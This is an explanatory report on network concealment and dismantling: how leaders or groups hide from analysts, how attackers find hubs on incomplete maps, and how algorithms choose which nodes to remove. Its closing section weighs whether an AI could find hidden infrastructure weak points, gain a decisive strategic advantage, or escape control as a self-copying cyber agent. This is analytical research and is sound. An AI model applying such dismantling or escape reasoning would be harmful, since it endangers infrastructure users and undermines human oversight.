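A random link in that model leads to the hub 5.8% of the time, so 50 random links find it with about 95% probability (1 − 0.942^50). Reaching a node once doesn't show that it is a hub, but reaching it repeatedly suggests it. With 80 random links, the probability of reaching this hub at least twice is about 95%. Full lists of neighbours reveal the hub faster. More than a fifth of all nodes are linked to it, so at least one of the lists of 12 random nodes includes it about 95% of the time.

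An attacker needs to see about 3/q random links to have a 95% chance of finding a node that holds a share q of the link ends. The largest hub in the standard scale-free model has 386 of 40,000 link ends, so finding it takes about 310 links. Finding a node with 12 links takes about 10,000, which is half of all the links in the network. This supports the suggestion by Xiao and colleagues that defenders may do better to hide medium-sized nodes.

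The Internet model's hub also stays hidden only if none of its 1,458 neighbours reveals its link to the hub. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of revealing the link, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 95%. For a node with 12 neighbours, it would be about 2%.

A hub can stay hidden from a searcher only if every source leaves out its links, the hub gives up some of them, or the searcher draws the wrong conclusions from them.

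### Giving up links without losing influence

Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016), in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, asked whether a leading member of a social network could look unimportant to analysts and still keep their influence. Their method is called ROAM, for "remove one, add many". It changes the real network, whereas the disguises in the earlier section on hiding nodes changed only the attacker's map. With a budget of b changes, the person who wants to hide takes two steps:

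1. Drop the link to one neighbour, preferably the one with the most links.
2. Connect that neighbour to b − 1 of one's other neighbours, preferably those with the fewest links.

The dropped neighbour is then two steps away instead of one, and several routes lead there.

Suppose the ten nodes of the earlier example are people and A, with six links, is their leader. With a budget of 4, A drops its link to D and connects D to E, F and G. In a second run, A drops its link to E and connects E to B, C and G. The table shows the effect. Influence is the average number of other people A would reach if each link passed it on with probability 0.15, the value Waniek and colleagues used in one of their two models.

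| | Before | After one run | After two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's links | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Most links held by anyone else | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Links in the whole network | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Chance that a random link end leads to A | 30% | 21% | 14% |
| A's influence | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Largest piece left if A is removed | 2 | 7 | 9 |

After two runs, E has the most links and A ties with D for second. A has lost about a sixth of its influence. ROAM limits the loss by adding indirect routes, and it can work better in denser networks, which have more such routes. Waniek and colleagues tested ROAM on terrorist networks, samples from social media sites and randomly generated networks, each time hiding the most central member. The member's rank fell, and fell further with larger budgets. In the main results, a budget of 4 maintained or increased the member's influence in four of six cases.

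The last row of the table shows a side effect, which is that the other nine people stay connected without A after two runs. Yeung and colleagues found the same effect in their criminal networks, using the score that averages the size of the largest piece over a whole attack. With a budget of at least 6 and at least eight runs, ROAM raised the score of the centralized networks by 0.003 to 0.15. One or two runs made no difference. For a fixed total number of changes, many small runs worked better than a few large ones. The gain was negligible in the London gang and the 'Ndrangheta, which were already decentralized.

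Yeung and colleagues attribute the gain to the fall in centralization, but the added links probably account for part of it. Eight runs of ROAM with a budget of 6 remove eight links and add up to 40. The New York cocaine ring had only 40 links, so it could end up with 72. The 'Ndrangheta network had 1,470, so 32 more would hardly change it. A fairer test would compare ROAM with adding the same number of links at random.

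The method suits small groups better than large hubs, because each run removes only one of the leader's links. In the standard scale-free model, the top 1% of nodes have at least 24 links. The largest hub, with 386, would need roughly 350 runs to drop out of the top 1%. With a budget of 4, those runs would remove about 350 links and add about 1,050, a total equal to 7% of the network's links. A router also can't transfer its connections to its neighbours without changing how traffic flows.

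### How hard it is to hide well

ROAM gives a good disguise but not necessarily the best one. Waniek and colleagues proved that finding the best one is NP-complete for two common measures of importance, betweenness and closeness (which is based on a person's average distance from everyone else). No known method can therefore always find it in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size. Minimizing one's own degree is easy, since it only means dropping links.

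Dey and Medya (2019), in *Covert Networks*, studied a version of the problem in which the leaders keep all their links and their followers add links among themselves until a set number of followers rank at least as high as every leader. In the ten-person example, raising D and E to A's original six links takes seven new links, one between D and E and three more for each. Each new link helps raise at most two people, so even a plan in which every link helps only one person needs at most twice the minimum. Dey and Medya give a method with this guarantee, and on synthetic networks it almost always came close to the minimum. The exact minimum is also easy to find if every leader's number of links is below a fixed limit.

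Hiding is much harder from an analyst who ranks people by core number. A person's core number is the largest k for which they belong to a group whose members each have at least k links inside the group. Raising it takes links among many people at once. Dey and Medya proved that hiding leaders from this measure by adding links is NP-complete, even when every leader has a core number of only 3. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a plan with fewer than about ln n times the minimum number of new links, where n is the number of people. For 1,000 people, that factor is about 7. An organization designed from scratch can avoid this difficulty, as one design by Waniek and other colleagues also hides its leaders from this measure.

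These proofs help a searcher less than they seem to, because they concern the best possible plan in the worst case, and someone in hiding needs only a plan that is good enough. Finding the best plan also requires a map of the whole network, which few members have, whereas a member can use ROAM knowing only their neighbours and those neighbours' links.

Groups can also hide. Waniek and Rahwan (2023), in *Network Members Can Hide from Group Centrality Measures*, studied measures that score a group as a unit. The simplest counts the outsiders linked to at least one member. Adding a link to a member can only raise such a score, so the group has to cut links. An outsider counts toward the simplest measure until all its links to the group are cut, so the best plan against that measure starts with the outsiders who have the fewest links to the group.

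In networks of 200 nodes, small enough for an exhaustive search, this plan usually achieved 50% to 100% of the best possible reduction on the other measures too, except for closeness in scale-free networks. Cutting links between members, which needs no cooperation from outsiders, usually worked worse than cutting the group's links at random.

Hiding worked best in small, sparse networks. One likely reason is that Waniek and Rahwan allowed one cut per member, which is a tenth of a group's links if members average ten links each and a quarter if they average four. The share is much smaller for hubs. The top 32 nodes of the Internet model hold about 7,000 link ends, so 32 cuts would remove less than 0.5% of them.

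Leaders must therefore give up connections to stay hidden, which researchers on covert groups call the trade-off between efficiency and secrecy. Some leaders can avoid it by spreading their contacts over several channels. A leader with 40 contacts could reach ten by phone, ten by email, ten through a messaging service and ten in person, and would look ordinary on each. But an analyst who combined the four records would count all 40. Waniek, Michalak and Rahwan (2019), in *Hiding in Multilayer Networks*, found that measures calculated over all channels together are harder to evade than those calculated separately for each one. For most measures, finding the best way to divide the contacts is again an NP-complete problem.

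### Guessing the missing links

An attacker can also fill in an incomplete map by guessing which links are missing. Many link prediction methods use the fact that two people with several contacts in common probably know each other. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient network disintegration under incomplete information*, found that recovering some of the missing links this way before an attack made the attack much more effective, on both synthetic and real networks. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Linkboost*, report a similar gain from a method designed to account for how rare real links are among all possible pairs. When only a small part of the map was missing, their attack on high-degree nodes did even better than one with the complete map. They suggest that the predicted links make structurally important nodes easier to identify, which is plausible because degree alone is not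 the best way to rank nodes even on a perfect map.

Link prediction could also expose a leader who used ROAM. After A's first run in the example, A and D have three neighbours in common, more than any other unlinked pair. A method that counts common neighbours would therefore predict the link to D that A has just dropped. After the second run, its top prediction would be A's former link to E. Neither link still exists, but both predictions correctly point to A as the former centre. ROAM creates this weakness because it always connects the dropped neighbour to the leader's other contacts.

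Link prediction helps the attacker most when hubs are modest in size. When hubs are very large, missing links hardly weaken the attack, so predicting them helps little. But link prediction only adds links between nodes already on the map, so it can't find a hub that is missing from it.

### Misleading measurements from outside

An outsider can learn part of a computer network's layout by sending test packets to many destinations and timing them, a technique called network tomography. If two routes share a stretch of the network, a delay there slows packets on both. An attacker who knew the exact delay on every link could in theory work out the whole tree of routes from a single starting point. A defender can alter the delays so that the attacker infers a different tree.

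Earlier defences assumed that the defender could recognize every test packet and knew which method the attacker would use. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RoTO*, drop both assumptions. They train a neural network to choose misleading delays while a simulated attacker tries to infer the layout despite them, and they add random noise to represent the defender's imperfect control. They tested the defence against four methods of inferring the layout and compared it with four earlier defences, using an artificial 25-node network and a 50-node network based on real infrastructure.

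Their main score is the link distance, the share of all links on the true map or the attacker's that appear on only one of the two. Against one standard inference method on the 25-node network, RoTO scored 0.377. They report this as a 42.6% improvement, but that is over the weakest earlier defence, which scored 0.264. The best earlier defence scored 0.343, so the gain over it was about 10%. Over all eight combinations of network and attack, the gain over the best earlier defence ranged from less than 1% to about 17%.

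The attacker still recovers most of the map. If the two maps have the same number of links, a link distance of 0.377 means the attacker has about 77% of the real links, compared with about 79% under the best earlier defence and 85% under the weakest. RoTO has a clearer advantage when the defender controls the delays imprecisely. At the highest noise level tested, its score against the same attack fell by about 10%, compared with about 28% for the best earlier defence.

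Errors of this size would not hide a very large hub, but neither test network has one, since their nodes average between three and four links. Missing links weaken an attack on such networks, so RoTO gives the defender a small gain.

### Hiding a group from machine learning

Analysts also look for groups, sets of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the outside. To hide a group, Waniek and colleagues proposed a second method, DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), in which members cut some of the links between them and add links to outsiders. It worked to varying degrees against seven standard detection methods.

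Newer detectors use graph neural networks, machine-learning models that combine the links with data about each node, such as a person's interests or a machine's type. Changing only a group's links may not hide it from these detectors, because its members' data still resemble one another. Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026), in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, measured which groups were hardest to hide. Two properties accounted for about four-fifths or more of what their statistical model could explain: how many links a group has to the outside compared with the inside, and how much its members' data differ from everyone else's.

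FCom-DICE extends DICE by choosing where each new outside link goes. It links a member of the group being hidden to the outside group that the member most resembles, then changes the member's data to match that group's average. In networks of 1,000 nodes, this helped most where groups were well separated. There, the average gain over plain DICE exceeded 2,000% on a measure of how widely the detector scatters the members. Where groups already overlapped in both links and data, the gains were as low as 2% to 8%.

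The 2,000% gain is relative to a very small number. Plain DICE never scored above about 0.175 on that measure, which runs from 0 to 1, and it scored lowest for well-separated groups. On three real networks, the gains were largest for Wikipedia pages, moderate for Bitcoin transactions and smallest for Facebook users. Against two weaker detectors, the gains were small and sometimes negative, mainly because those detectors already had trouble finding the groups.

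Hiding this well takes many changes. FCom-DICE reached its full effect when the changes equalled 20% to 30% of the links inside the group. A tight group of 60 people with 25 links each has about 750 internal links, so it would need roughly 150 to 220 changes. Manatova and colleagues also tested whether the changes would be noticeable in the distribution of degrees, and the altered networks passed only when the changes were at most 15%. A group that wants the full effect may therefore be noticed. The experiments also ran the detector on the altered network as if it were genuine. An analyst who expected such changes might look for members whose data suddenly matched another group's average.

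### Games of hiding and seeking

Most of these studies fix one side's method and test the other's. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks*, instead study a game in which each side chooses its best plan while allowing for the other's. The hider builds a connected network of n nodes and places a target in it. The seeker enters at a known point and visits one node at a time, seeing only the neighbours of the nodes already visited. The hider wants a long search but also wants the target close to the entrance, where it is easier to use.

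If the hider can afford only enough links to connect the network, one best design is a "palm tree". A single line of nodes leads from the entrance to a hub, and all the remaining nodes hang from the hub. The target is one of these, chosen at random. The seeker has no choice but to follow the line, and then has to try identical nodes one after another. If the target is d steps from the entrance, the search takes an average of

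(n + d − 1)/2

steps. With 100 nodes and a distance of 5, that is 52 steps, or about half of the network. Placing the target one step further away adds only half a step to the search, so the protection comes mainly from the number of identical nodes and hardly at all from distance.

With one extra link, the hider can add a loop as a decoy. Suppose the entrance lies on a large loop and a separate line of five links leads from the entrance to the target. Two of the seeker's three possible routes then lead into the loop, so a seeker who follows each route to its end before trying another will go round the whole loop first two times in three. In the 100-node example, the average search rises from 52 steps to about 68. But a seeker who knows roughly how far away the target can be will search the nearby nodes first. Bloch and colleagues give a strategy along these lines that brings the average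 back close to its value without a loop.

The palm tree hides a target with a single link, but it doesn't hide its hub, which every search has to pass through. Bloch and colleagues also describe a game from 2020 in which the seeker sees the whole network but doesn't know which node is the leader. The seeker picks one node and wins if the leader is that node or one of its neighbours. One of the hider's best designs is a ring, where everyone has two links and all positions look the same. In a ring of 100 people, the seeker wins 3% of the time. Another of the best designs has a well-connected core, with the leader at the edge.

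In both games, the target avoids detection by not being a hub, and the organization has to work without its leader at the centre. In the ring of 100, a message between two random people travels about 25 links on average, compared with at most two if everyone were linked to a hub.

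## Whether better algorithms find targets that simple ranking misses

An attacker can gain an advantage from a better map or from better calculations on the same map. Hidden hubs and missing links make the map worse. But even with the same complete map, two attackers can choose different targets, because removing the best-connected nodes in order isn't always the best plan.

### The dismantling problem

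Network dismantling is the task of finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves no connected piece larger than a chosen size, often 5% or 10% of the network. It is NP-hard, at least as hard as the NP-complete disguise problems in the previous section, so no known method solves it both exactly and quickly on large networks.

Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling*, point to the strictest version of network dismantling, in which no two surviving nodes may be linked. The attacker must then remove at least one end of every link, and finding the smallest set of nodes that does this is NP-hard. For large networks, researchers therefore use methods that find good sets but don't guarantee the smallest one.

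### A node with two links

Suppose a network has two clusters of seven nodes. In each cluster, a hub links to the other six nodes, which also link to one another in a ring. A fifteenth node, X, joins the clusters by linking to ring node R in one and ring node S in the other. The hubs have six links each, R and S have four, the other ring nodes have three, and X has only two.

Removing one or both hubs leaves the remaining nodes connected, because the rings still hold the clusters together. Removing X splits the network into two pieces of seven nodes. An attacker who keeps removing the best-connected remaining node takes both hubs and then R or S, and so needs three removals to split the network.

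The best targets change if the attacker wants no piece larger than three nodes. That takes at least three removals in each cluster: the hub, the ring node next to X and a ring node on the far side. Once R and S have gone, X is isolated and removing it gains nothing, so the best single target isn't in the best set, as in the earlier example of two towns. In *Network dismantling*, Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016) reach the same general conclusion, that the best set can't be put together from nodes that do well individually. Removing the best-connected node each time is still nearly perfect for this stricter goal, taking six removals, or seven with unlucky ties.

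### Looking beyond a node's own links

Recalculated degree, the method in the example, looks only at each node's own links. Flaviano Morone and Hernán Makse proposed a measure in 2015, called collective influence, that also counts the links of nodes a set number of steps away. For a node v and a distance r, it is

CI(v) = (k_v − 1) · (sum of k_u − 1 over every node u exactly r steps from v),

where k is a node's current degree. The attacker removes the node with the highest score, recalculates and repeats. A node scores highly if it has many links and they lead towards other well-connected nodes.

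| Node | Links | Collective influence, r = 1 | Collective influence, r = 2 | Largest piece left if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 6 | 65 | 5 | 14 |
| R or S | 4 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| X | 2 | 6 | 18 | 7 |

Collective influence picks a hub at a distance of one, as degree does. At a distance of two, it picks R or S, and removing either does almost as much damage as removing X. Betweenness ranks X first because all 49 shortest paths between the clusters run through it, but computing betweenness requires the whole network. Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay explain that the theory behind collective influence is exact only where a node's surroundings contain no loops.

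### Breaking cycles, then cutting trees

A cycle is a closed loop of links, which gives the nodes on it a second route to one another. A network without cycles consists of trees, in which losing any link splits a tree in two. Braunstein and colleagues therefore proposed a method in three stages, called Min-Sum:

1. Remove a small set of nodes that breaks every cycle.
2. Cut the remaining trees into pieces below the chosen size.
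3. Put back any removed node whose return doesn't create a piece that is too large.

The tree-cutting stage is the only one with a known fast and exact solution. *Fast and simple decycling and dismantling of networks* (2016) describes a simpler way to break the cycles, called CoreHD. It sets aside nodes with one link or none, since they can't lie on a cycle, until every remaining node has at least two links. It then removes the best-connected node from what is left, which is called the 2-core, and repeats both steps until no cycle remains. The paper recommends CoreHD as the first choice in many applications because it is simple and fast.

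A tree has one link fewer than it has nodes, so a network with more links than nodes must contain cycles. Removing a node with k links reduces the surplus of links over nodes by at most k − 1, which is why degree is a good guide to breaking cycles. In a random network with an average of three links per node, the surplus is half the number of nodes. Even if every removal reduced the surplus by the maximum amount, an attacker would have to remove at least 9% of the nodes, starting with the best-connected, to break every cycle.

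On sparse synthetic networks, the methods that Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay tested had to remove 14% to 16% of the nodes. In random networks of this density, a perfect algorithm could therefore reduce the number of removals needed to break the cycles by at most about two-fifths.

In methods that break a network's cycles and then cut the remaining trees, breaking the cycles accounted for 86% to 90% of all removals when the trees were cut in the best possible way. It helped to consider all the cycles together before choosing the next one to break, but scoring nodes by collective influence did no better than scoring them by degree on one kind of synthetic network and worse on the other. The best version tested reduced the largest piece of a random network to 5% after removing 19.1% of the nodes, compared with 19.3% for CoreHD. This difference was much smaller than the variation from one random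 network to the next.

Breaking every cycle in a dense network requires removing many nodes. On two real contact networks, cycle-breaking methods had to remove 42.5% to 61.4% of the nodes. Many of those cycles are short loops inside tight clusters, which do little to connect distant parts of the network. In the 15-node example, breaking every cycle takes four removals, two in each cluster, although removing X alone would separate the clusters.

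### Methods that learn from small networks

Machine-learning methods learn which nodes to remove by training on small networks, then apply what they have learned to large ones. *Machine learning dismantling and early-warning signals of disintegration in complex systems* describes GDM, a 2021 method that learned from small synthetic networks for which the best attack was known. FINDER, from 2020, used reinforcement learning. It trained by trial and error on small random networks and received a reward for breaking them up quickly.

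Both GDM and FINDER start from features that their designers chose, such as a node's degree. In *Learning Network Dismantling without Handcrafted Inputs*, Tian, Ferraro and colleagues (2025) introduced MIND, a method that uses only the links. They trained it with eight million practice attacks on 10,000 synthetic networks of 100 to 200 nodes, rewired so that some had separate clusters and others had hubs that rarely linked to each other. They then tested it on real networks of up to 1.4 million nodes.

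The score was the size of the largest piece, averaged over the whole attack and scaled so that MIND's average was 100. GDM scored 104 and the best conventional method, explosive immunization, scored 108, so MIND improved on the best earlier methods by about 4% to 7%. Explosive immunization adds nodes to an empty network in an order that delays the appearance of a giant component, then reverses that order to plan the attack.

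Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute announced another method, CritRL, on December 3, 2026, as a model "to prevent network failures" (Targeted News Service, 2026). The paper appeared in *Nature Communications*. According to a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), CritRL also uses reinforcement learning. Researchers trained it on four kinds of artificial network with only 40 to 50 nodes each, then applied it to real networks with thousands of nodes.

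The researchers also applied CritRL to three sets of genetic data, each from ten patients, and the genes it ranked highly included more known cancer genes than expected by chance. Antipov doesn't report how CritRL scored against other dismantling methods, and notes that the researchers have not yet tested whether it can prevent real failures.

### How much better the best methods are

These studies tested different networks and competing methods, so their scores can't be compared directly. In *NETBREAKER*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran 30 methods on the same 185 networks, which had between 14 and 1.69 million nodes. They counted a network as dismantled when its largest piece held at most 10% of the nodes. The table gives each method's median f_c on the networks it completed.

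| Method | Type | Median f_c | Networks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | No ranking | 0.773 | 100% |
| Degree, ranked once | Simple ranking | 0.200 | 100% |
| Degree, recalculated | Simple ranking | 0.161 | 100% |
| Betweenness, recalculated | Ranking by paths | 0.103 | 67% |
| Collective influence | Ranking by surroundings | 0.137 | 95% |
| CoreHD | Cycle-breaking | 0.107 | 100% |
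| Min-Sum | Cycle-breaking | 0.109 | 97% |
| FINDER | Learned | 0.153 | 100% |
| MIND | Learned | 0.147 | 85% |
| GDM | Learned | 0.161 | 92% |
| GDM with nodes put back | Learned | 0.122 | 90% |

Recalculated degree, CoreHD and random removal all completed every network, so their medians are comparable. Recalculated degree achieves 92% of the reduction in f_c that CoreHD achieves relative to random removal. But CoreHD still needs a third fewer removals than recalculated degree, or about 540 fewer in a network of 10,000 nodes.

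Yang and colleagues conclude that learned methods don't yet consistently outperform the strong conventional ones. When they counted a failed run as worse than any completed one, three cycle-breaking methods came first and the best learned method came fifth. Even when they averaged over the attack, much as Tian and colleagues did, explosive immunization ranked first and MIND fourth. The choice of networks and the treatment of failed runs probably explain part of the difference between the two studies.

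Much of the gain credited to learning seems to come from putting removed nodes back at the end. Without that step, GDM's median f_c was 0.161, the same as for recalculated degree; with it, the median fell to 0.122. An earlier study described by Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay found that this step largely determines how methods rank. CoreHD also uses it, but Yang and colleagues didn't try it with recalculated degree, so the table may overstate how much simple ranking misses.

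More computing time didn't help either. CoreHD typically finished in under two seconds, while a method that used a language model to write scoring programs typically took 78 minutes. The slower method completed only 55% of the networks, and its median f_c of 0.195 was worse than that of recalculated degree. It dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could design.

### A collapse without warning

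In *Criticality and universality in network dismantling*, Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues (2026) studied how networks fall apart under a nearly optimal attack, in which they removed links instead of nodes, always choosing the link most involved in loops.

A connected network of N nodes can stay connected with only N − 1 links. An attack that removes links only from cycles can therefore remove all the others without disconnecting any nodes. In a large network with an average of four links per node, this means removing about half of the links. The remaining network is a tree, and its giant component disappears abruptly as the attack removes more links.

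This final stage looked much the same in random networks and in scale-free networks with gamma from 2.1 to 3.5. The longest route in the final tree, meaning the largest number of links separating any two nodes, grew as the tree's size to the power of about 0.88. A tree ten times larger would therefore have a longest route about 7.6 times longer. Most of the 217 real networks the researchers tested, all with fewer than 10,000 nodes, fit a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that one theory, largely independent of a network's structure, could describe the collapse.

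Cirigliano and colleagues note that every method that keeps removing links from cycles reaches the same threshold in an infinitely large network. A better algorithm changes what happens before that point but doesn't reduce the number of links the attacker has to remove. This result only partly applies to removing nodes, because removing one node can break many cycles at once, so the choice of node matters.

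The abrupt collapse is a problem for defenders because the giant component hardly shrinks until the end, so its size gives no warning. Cirigliano and colleagues call for new indicators. Route length might be one, since routes are short in an intact random network and very long in the final tree, but the researchers did not test it.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on nodes can end in a similar way. The biggest single drop in the size of the largest piece was typically 18% of the network under CoreHD and 5% under recalculated degree. On average, 58% of all pairs of nodes were still connected during CoreHD's attack, compared with 42% during the recalculated-degree attack. So although CoreHD needs fewer removals in total, it can leave more of the network working if defenders stop the attack early.

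### Where better calculation pays

Better algorithms can save few removals where hubs dominate, because simple ranking already needs few. On Xiao and Xiao's Internet model, simple ranking needs only about 175 removals, or 2.7% of the nodes, so even a perfect algorithm could save no more than that. The saving could still matter to an attacker who can remove only 50 nodes. There is much more to save in a random network with four links per node, where a fixed ranking by degree has an f_c of 0.36.

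Yang and colleagues offer some indirect support. They compared one method of each type, and a cycle-breaking method did best in seven of the eight fields their networks came from. Recalculated betweenness did best in the eighth, transport, which includes road networks with few hubs but also airline networks with many. Recalculating betweenness takes so long that the calculation did not finish for any network with more than 100,000 nodes. Yang and colleagues did not sort the results by how much hubs dominate, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

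### Better calculation on a faulty map

Yang and colleagues gave every method a complete map without loads or directions, as dismantling studies usually do. A more sophisticated method can depend more on the map being complete, because an incomplete map can show that a hub has many links but can't rule out a second route around a node. In the 15-node example, X matters only because nothing else joins the two clusters. If the map omitted a link between two other ring nodes, one in each cluster, removing X would leave the other 14 nodes connected.

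Some researchers build this uncertainty into the problem. They give each link a probability of existing and look for the nodes whose removal leaves the fewest connected pairs on average. *Heuristic algorithms for the stochastic critical node detection problem* (2025) is part of this work. Suppose that each of X's two links exists with probability p and that every other link is certain. Removing X always leaves two clusters of seven, with 42 connected pairs. Removing R, a neighbour of X with four links, leaves a cluster of six and a cluster of seven, with 36 connected pairs, plus another seven if X is linked to S. The average is 36 + 7p, so X is the better target if its links are certain, but R is better if p is below 6/7, or about 86%.

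This approach covers only links whose probabilities the planner can estimate. Nodes missing from the map are a harder problem, which better algorithms probably don't solve. Yeung and colleagues tested a machine-learning attack on criminal networks, and hiding members weakened even that.

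## Whether an AI could find leverage that human defenders cannot see

Better algorithms find some targets that simple ranking misses, but they all depend on a good map. An AI that drew the map itself might find weak points in infrastructure or organizations that the people defending them don't know about. The argument that this would give it great power has five premises:

1. An AI can fuse scattered records into one map.
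2. It can infer links that no record states.
3. The map shows weak points that their owners have missed.
4. The AI, or someone using it, can act on those weak points.
5. Defenders can't close them in time.

The conclusion follows only if all five are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about a third. An AI could also do great damage by attacking targets that everyone knows are important, but evidence of that danger doesn't show that hidden leverage exists.

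### What the network results support

The experiments with incomplete maps suggest that a fuller map can be valuable. An AI that alone knew of the largest hub in Xiao and Xiao's Internet model would gain a great deal, but defenders are unlikely to overlook a hub that large. In a random network, an attacker with a perfect ranking of nodes by degree does little better than one who compares ten random nodes at a time. Inferring missing links helps most where hubs are modest in size, and it can't reveal a hub missing from the map.

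The small examples in earlier sections are the best support for the idea that a map can show overlooked weak points. A node with two links can be the only bridge between two clusters, and two power lines that look minor individually can be the worst pair to lose. Ranking nodes by degree misses the bridge, and ranking lines one at a time misses the pair. But finding a bridge requires a nearly complete map.

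Most network models assume that every strike succeeds and that nobody repairs or rewires the network during the attack, so they are of little use for judging whether an attacker can act on a weak point or whether defenders can close it in time.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis collected. One is that cyberspace is a scale-free network. That description fits maps of the Web and of the networks that make up the Internet better than maps of physical routers. Where it is true, hidden leverage is less likely, because the very large hubs are easy to find and errors in the map barely weaken an attack on them. An ordinary attacker could then do almost as much damage as an AI with a perfect map. The AI would have a larger advantage in systems without big hubs,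 such as power grids, where the weak points depend on alternative routes and spare capacity.

Another proposition on the list is that the Internet has common-mode failures, in which one fault brings down many parts at once. Two machines that never exchange a message may still run the same faulty software, which then acts as a hub that no map of connections shows. An AI that worked out which systems share which components could find these weak points even where every connection is already known.

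### The case for a decisive advantage

The most ambitious version of the argument ends in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Bostrom ties it to the ability to create a "singleton", a permanent world government with a single decision-maker, and use it to dictate the future.

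In the same post, pimpale separates capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while secret. A map of unseen weak points would mostly belong with the secret ones, because defenders who learned of a weak point could start to close it. The map's owner could not easily use it as a threat, since a convincing threat might reveal a weak point. To benefit, the owner would probably have to attack. For this reason, pimpale expects secret capabilities to cause more harm.

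The attacker's advantage also depends on how fast AI improves. If one AI went from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, its owner could be the only one with a superhuman map. If progress takes months or years, pimpale argues, several projects would improve together and none would have a large lead. Defenders could then use mapping tools nearly as good as the attacker's.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of military advantage from AI. A state with a "strategic monopoly" completely dominates its rivals, while one with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue them without removing their nuclear deterrent. They class an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure as a means to subnuclear dominance. So even on their account, full knowledge of a rival's infrastructure would not be decisive by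 itself.

The route to a monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe depends more directly on finding hidden things. AI might locate nuclear submarines and every hardened mobile missile launcher, which would leave a rival unable to strike back. These weapons resemble hidden hubs because they are safe only while they are missing from the enemy's map. An attacker would need an almost complete map, since a few surviving weapons may be enough to retaliate. Suppose a state has ten hidden launchers and its enemy has a 90% chance of locating each one independently. The enemy would find all ten only about 35% of the time. To find all ten with 95% probability, it would need a 99.5% chance of locating each. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to sabotage an AI project that seems likely to produce a monopoly.

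*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that autonomous agents could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent if states built them for cyberwar and then lost control of them. States would probably design such agents to attack power, fuel and water, because threatening those services gives a state influence over its rivals. An escaped agent could copy itself across many countries, and defenders would have to find every copy. They would then be like an attacker with an incomplete map, because copies they missed could replace the ones they removed.

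Dubber and Lazar judged in 2025 that AI tools could already handle most stages of a cyberattack, and that the main thing missing was an agent that could reliably plan a whole operation. This supports the claim that an AI could act on a weak point, but not that it would know something defenders don't. Dubber and Lazar cite two 2017 computer worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused more than $14 billion of damage though they could not adapt. Such worms don't need a map of the world's networks, because they spread from one vulnerable machine to the next.

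### Why knowing about a weak point may not be enough

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and asked how AI might change each. The answers varied so much across the arguments that Lohn could not give a single verdict.

Knowing where a weak point is does not give an attacker access to it. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and monitoring for unusual behaviour, and a mistake at any stage can end the attack. If each of four independent barriers stops half of the attempts that reach it, about 6% of attempts succeed. But AI could make it easier to try many times, and 40 independent attempts at those odds would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. Lohn notes that more attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attacker and trace the source of the attacks.

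Systems also have spare capacity and ways to keep operating. Defenders can limit the damage in advance with secure backups, manual controls and, for elections, paper ballots. They can also change a network's settings so that a route an attacker found last month no longer works. Even a perfect map of the connections would overestimate the damage if it left out this spare capacity. Maps of power grids that leave out loads overestimate damage in the same way.

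Some of these protections may weaken as AI spreads. Lohn warns that people who stop operating a system by hand may lose the skill, and that new equipment may have no manual controls. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) also expect AI to replace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to step in. They argue that AI adoption in US infrastructure is already outpacing safeguards.

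The same map would also let defenders decide what to protect. They can scan their own networks openly, store the results and take their time analysing them with large AI models, whereas an intruder who sent a gigabyte of software out for analysis would risk detection. Lohn also suggests that widely available expert-level AI would help small organizations most, since large companies can already afford skilled security teams.

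Pimpale reports similar doubts about decisive advantage in general. Turning intelligence into a working weapon may take energy, physical experiments and time. The victim may still be able to retaliate, and the leader's secrets may leak.

### How well AI maps infrastructure

US officials say AI already helps them find grid vulnerabilities and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Argonne National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory, studies how the grid supports and relies on water, wastewater, communications and transport (*Enhancing the Reliability, Resilience and Adaptability of America’s Electric Grid*). These dependencies have grown since the 2003 blackout, which affected more than 50 million people, according to the laboratory's *Argonne’s multidisciplinary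 teams strengthen and secure America’s complex electrical grid*. Defenders are therefore also mapping these networks together, but these general descriptions don't establish how much the maps miss.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy, an AI tool that helps utilities detect attacks cuts the work on system data from two months to a few hours, and detects and locates cyber threats with 95% accuracy. The value of that accuracy depends on how rare attacks are. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, and the tool judges both attacks and harmless events correctly 95% of the time, it would raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 events, of which about one would be real. The department says the next phase of research will deal with hallucinations, the invented or incorrect data that such models sometimes produce.

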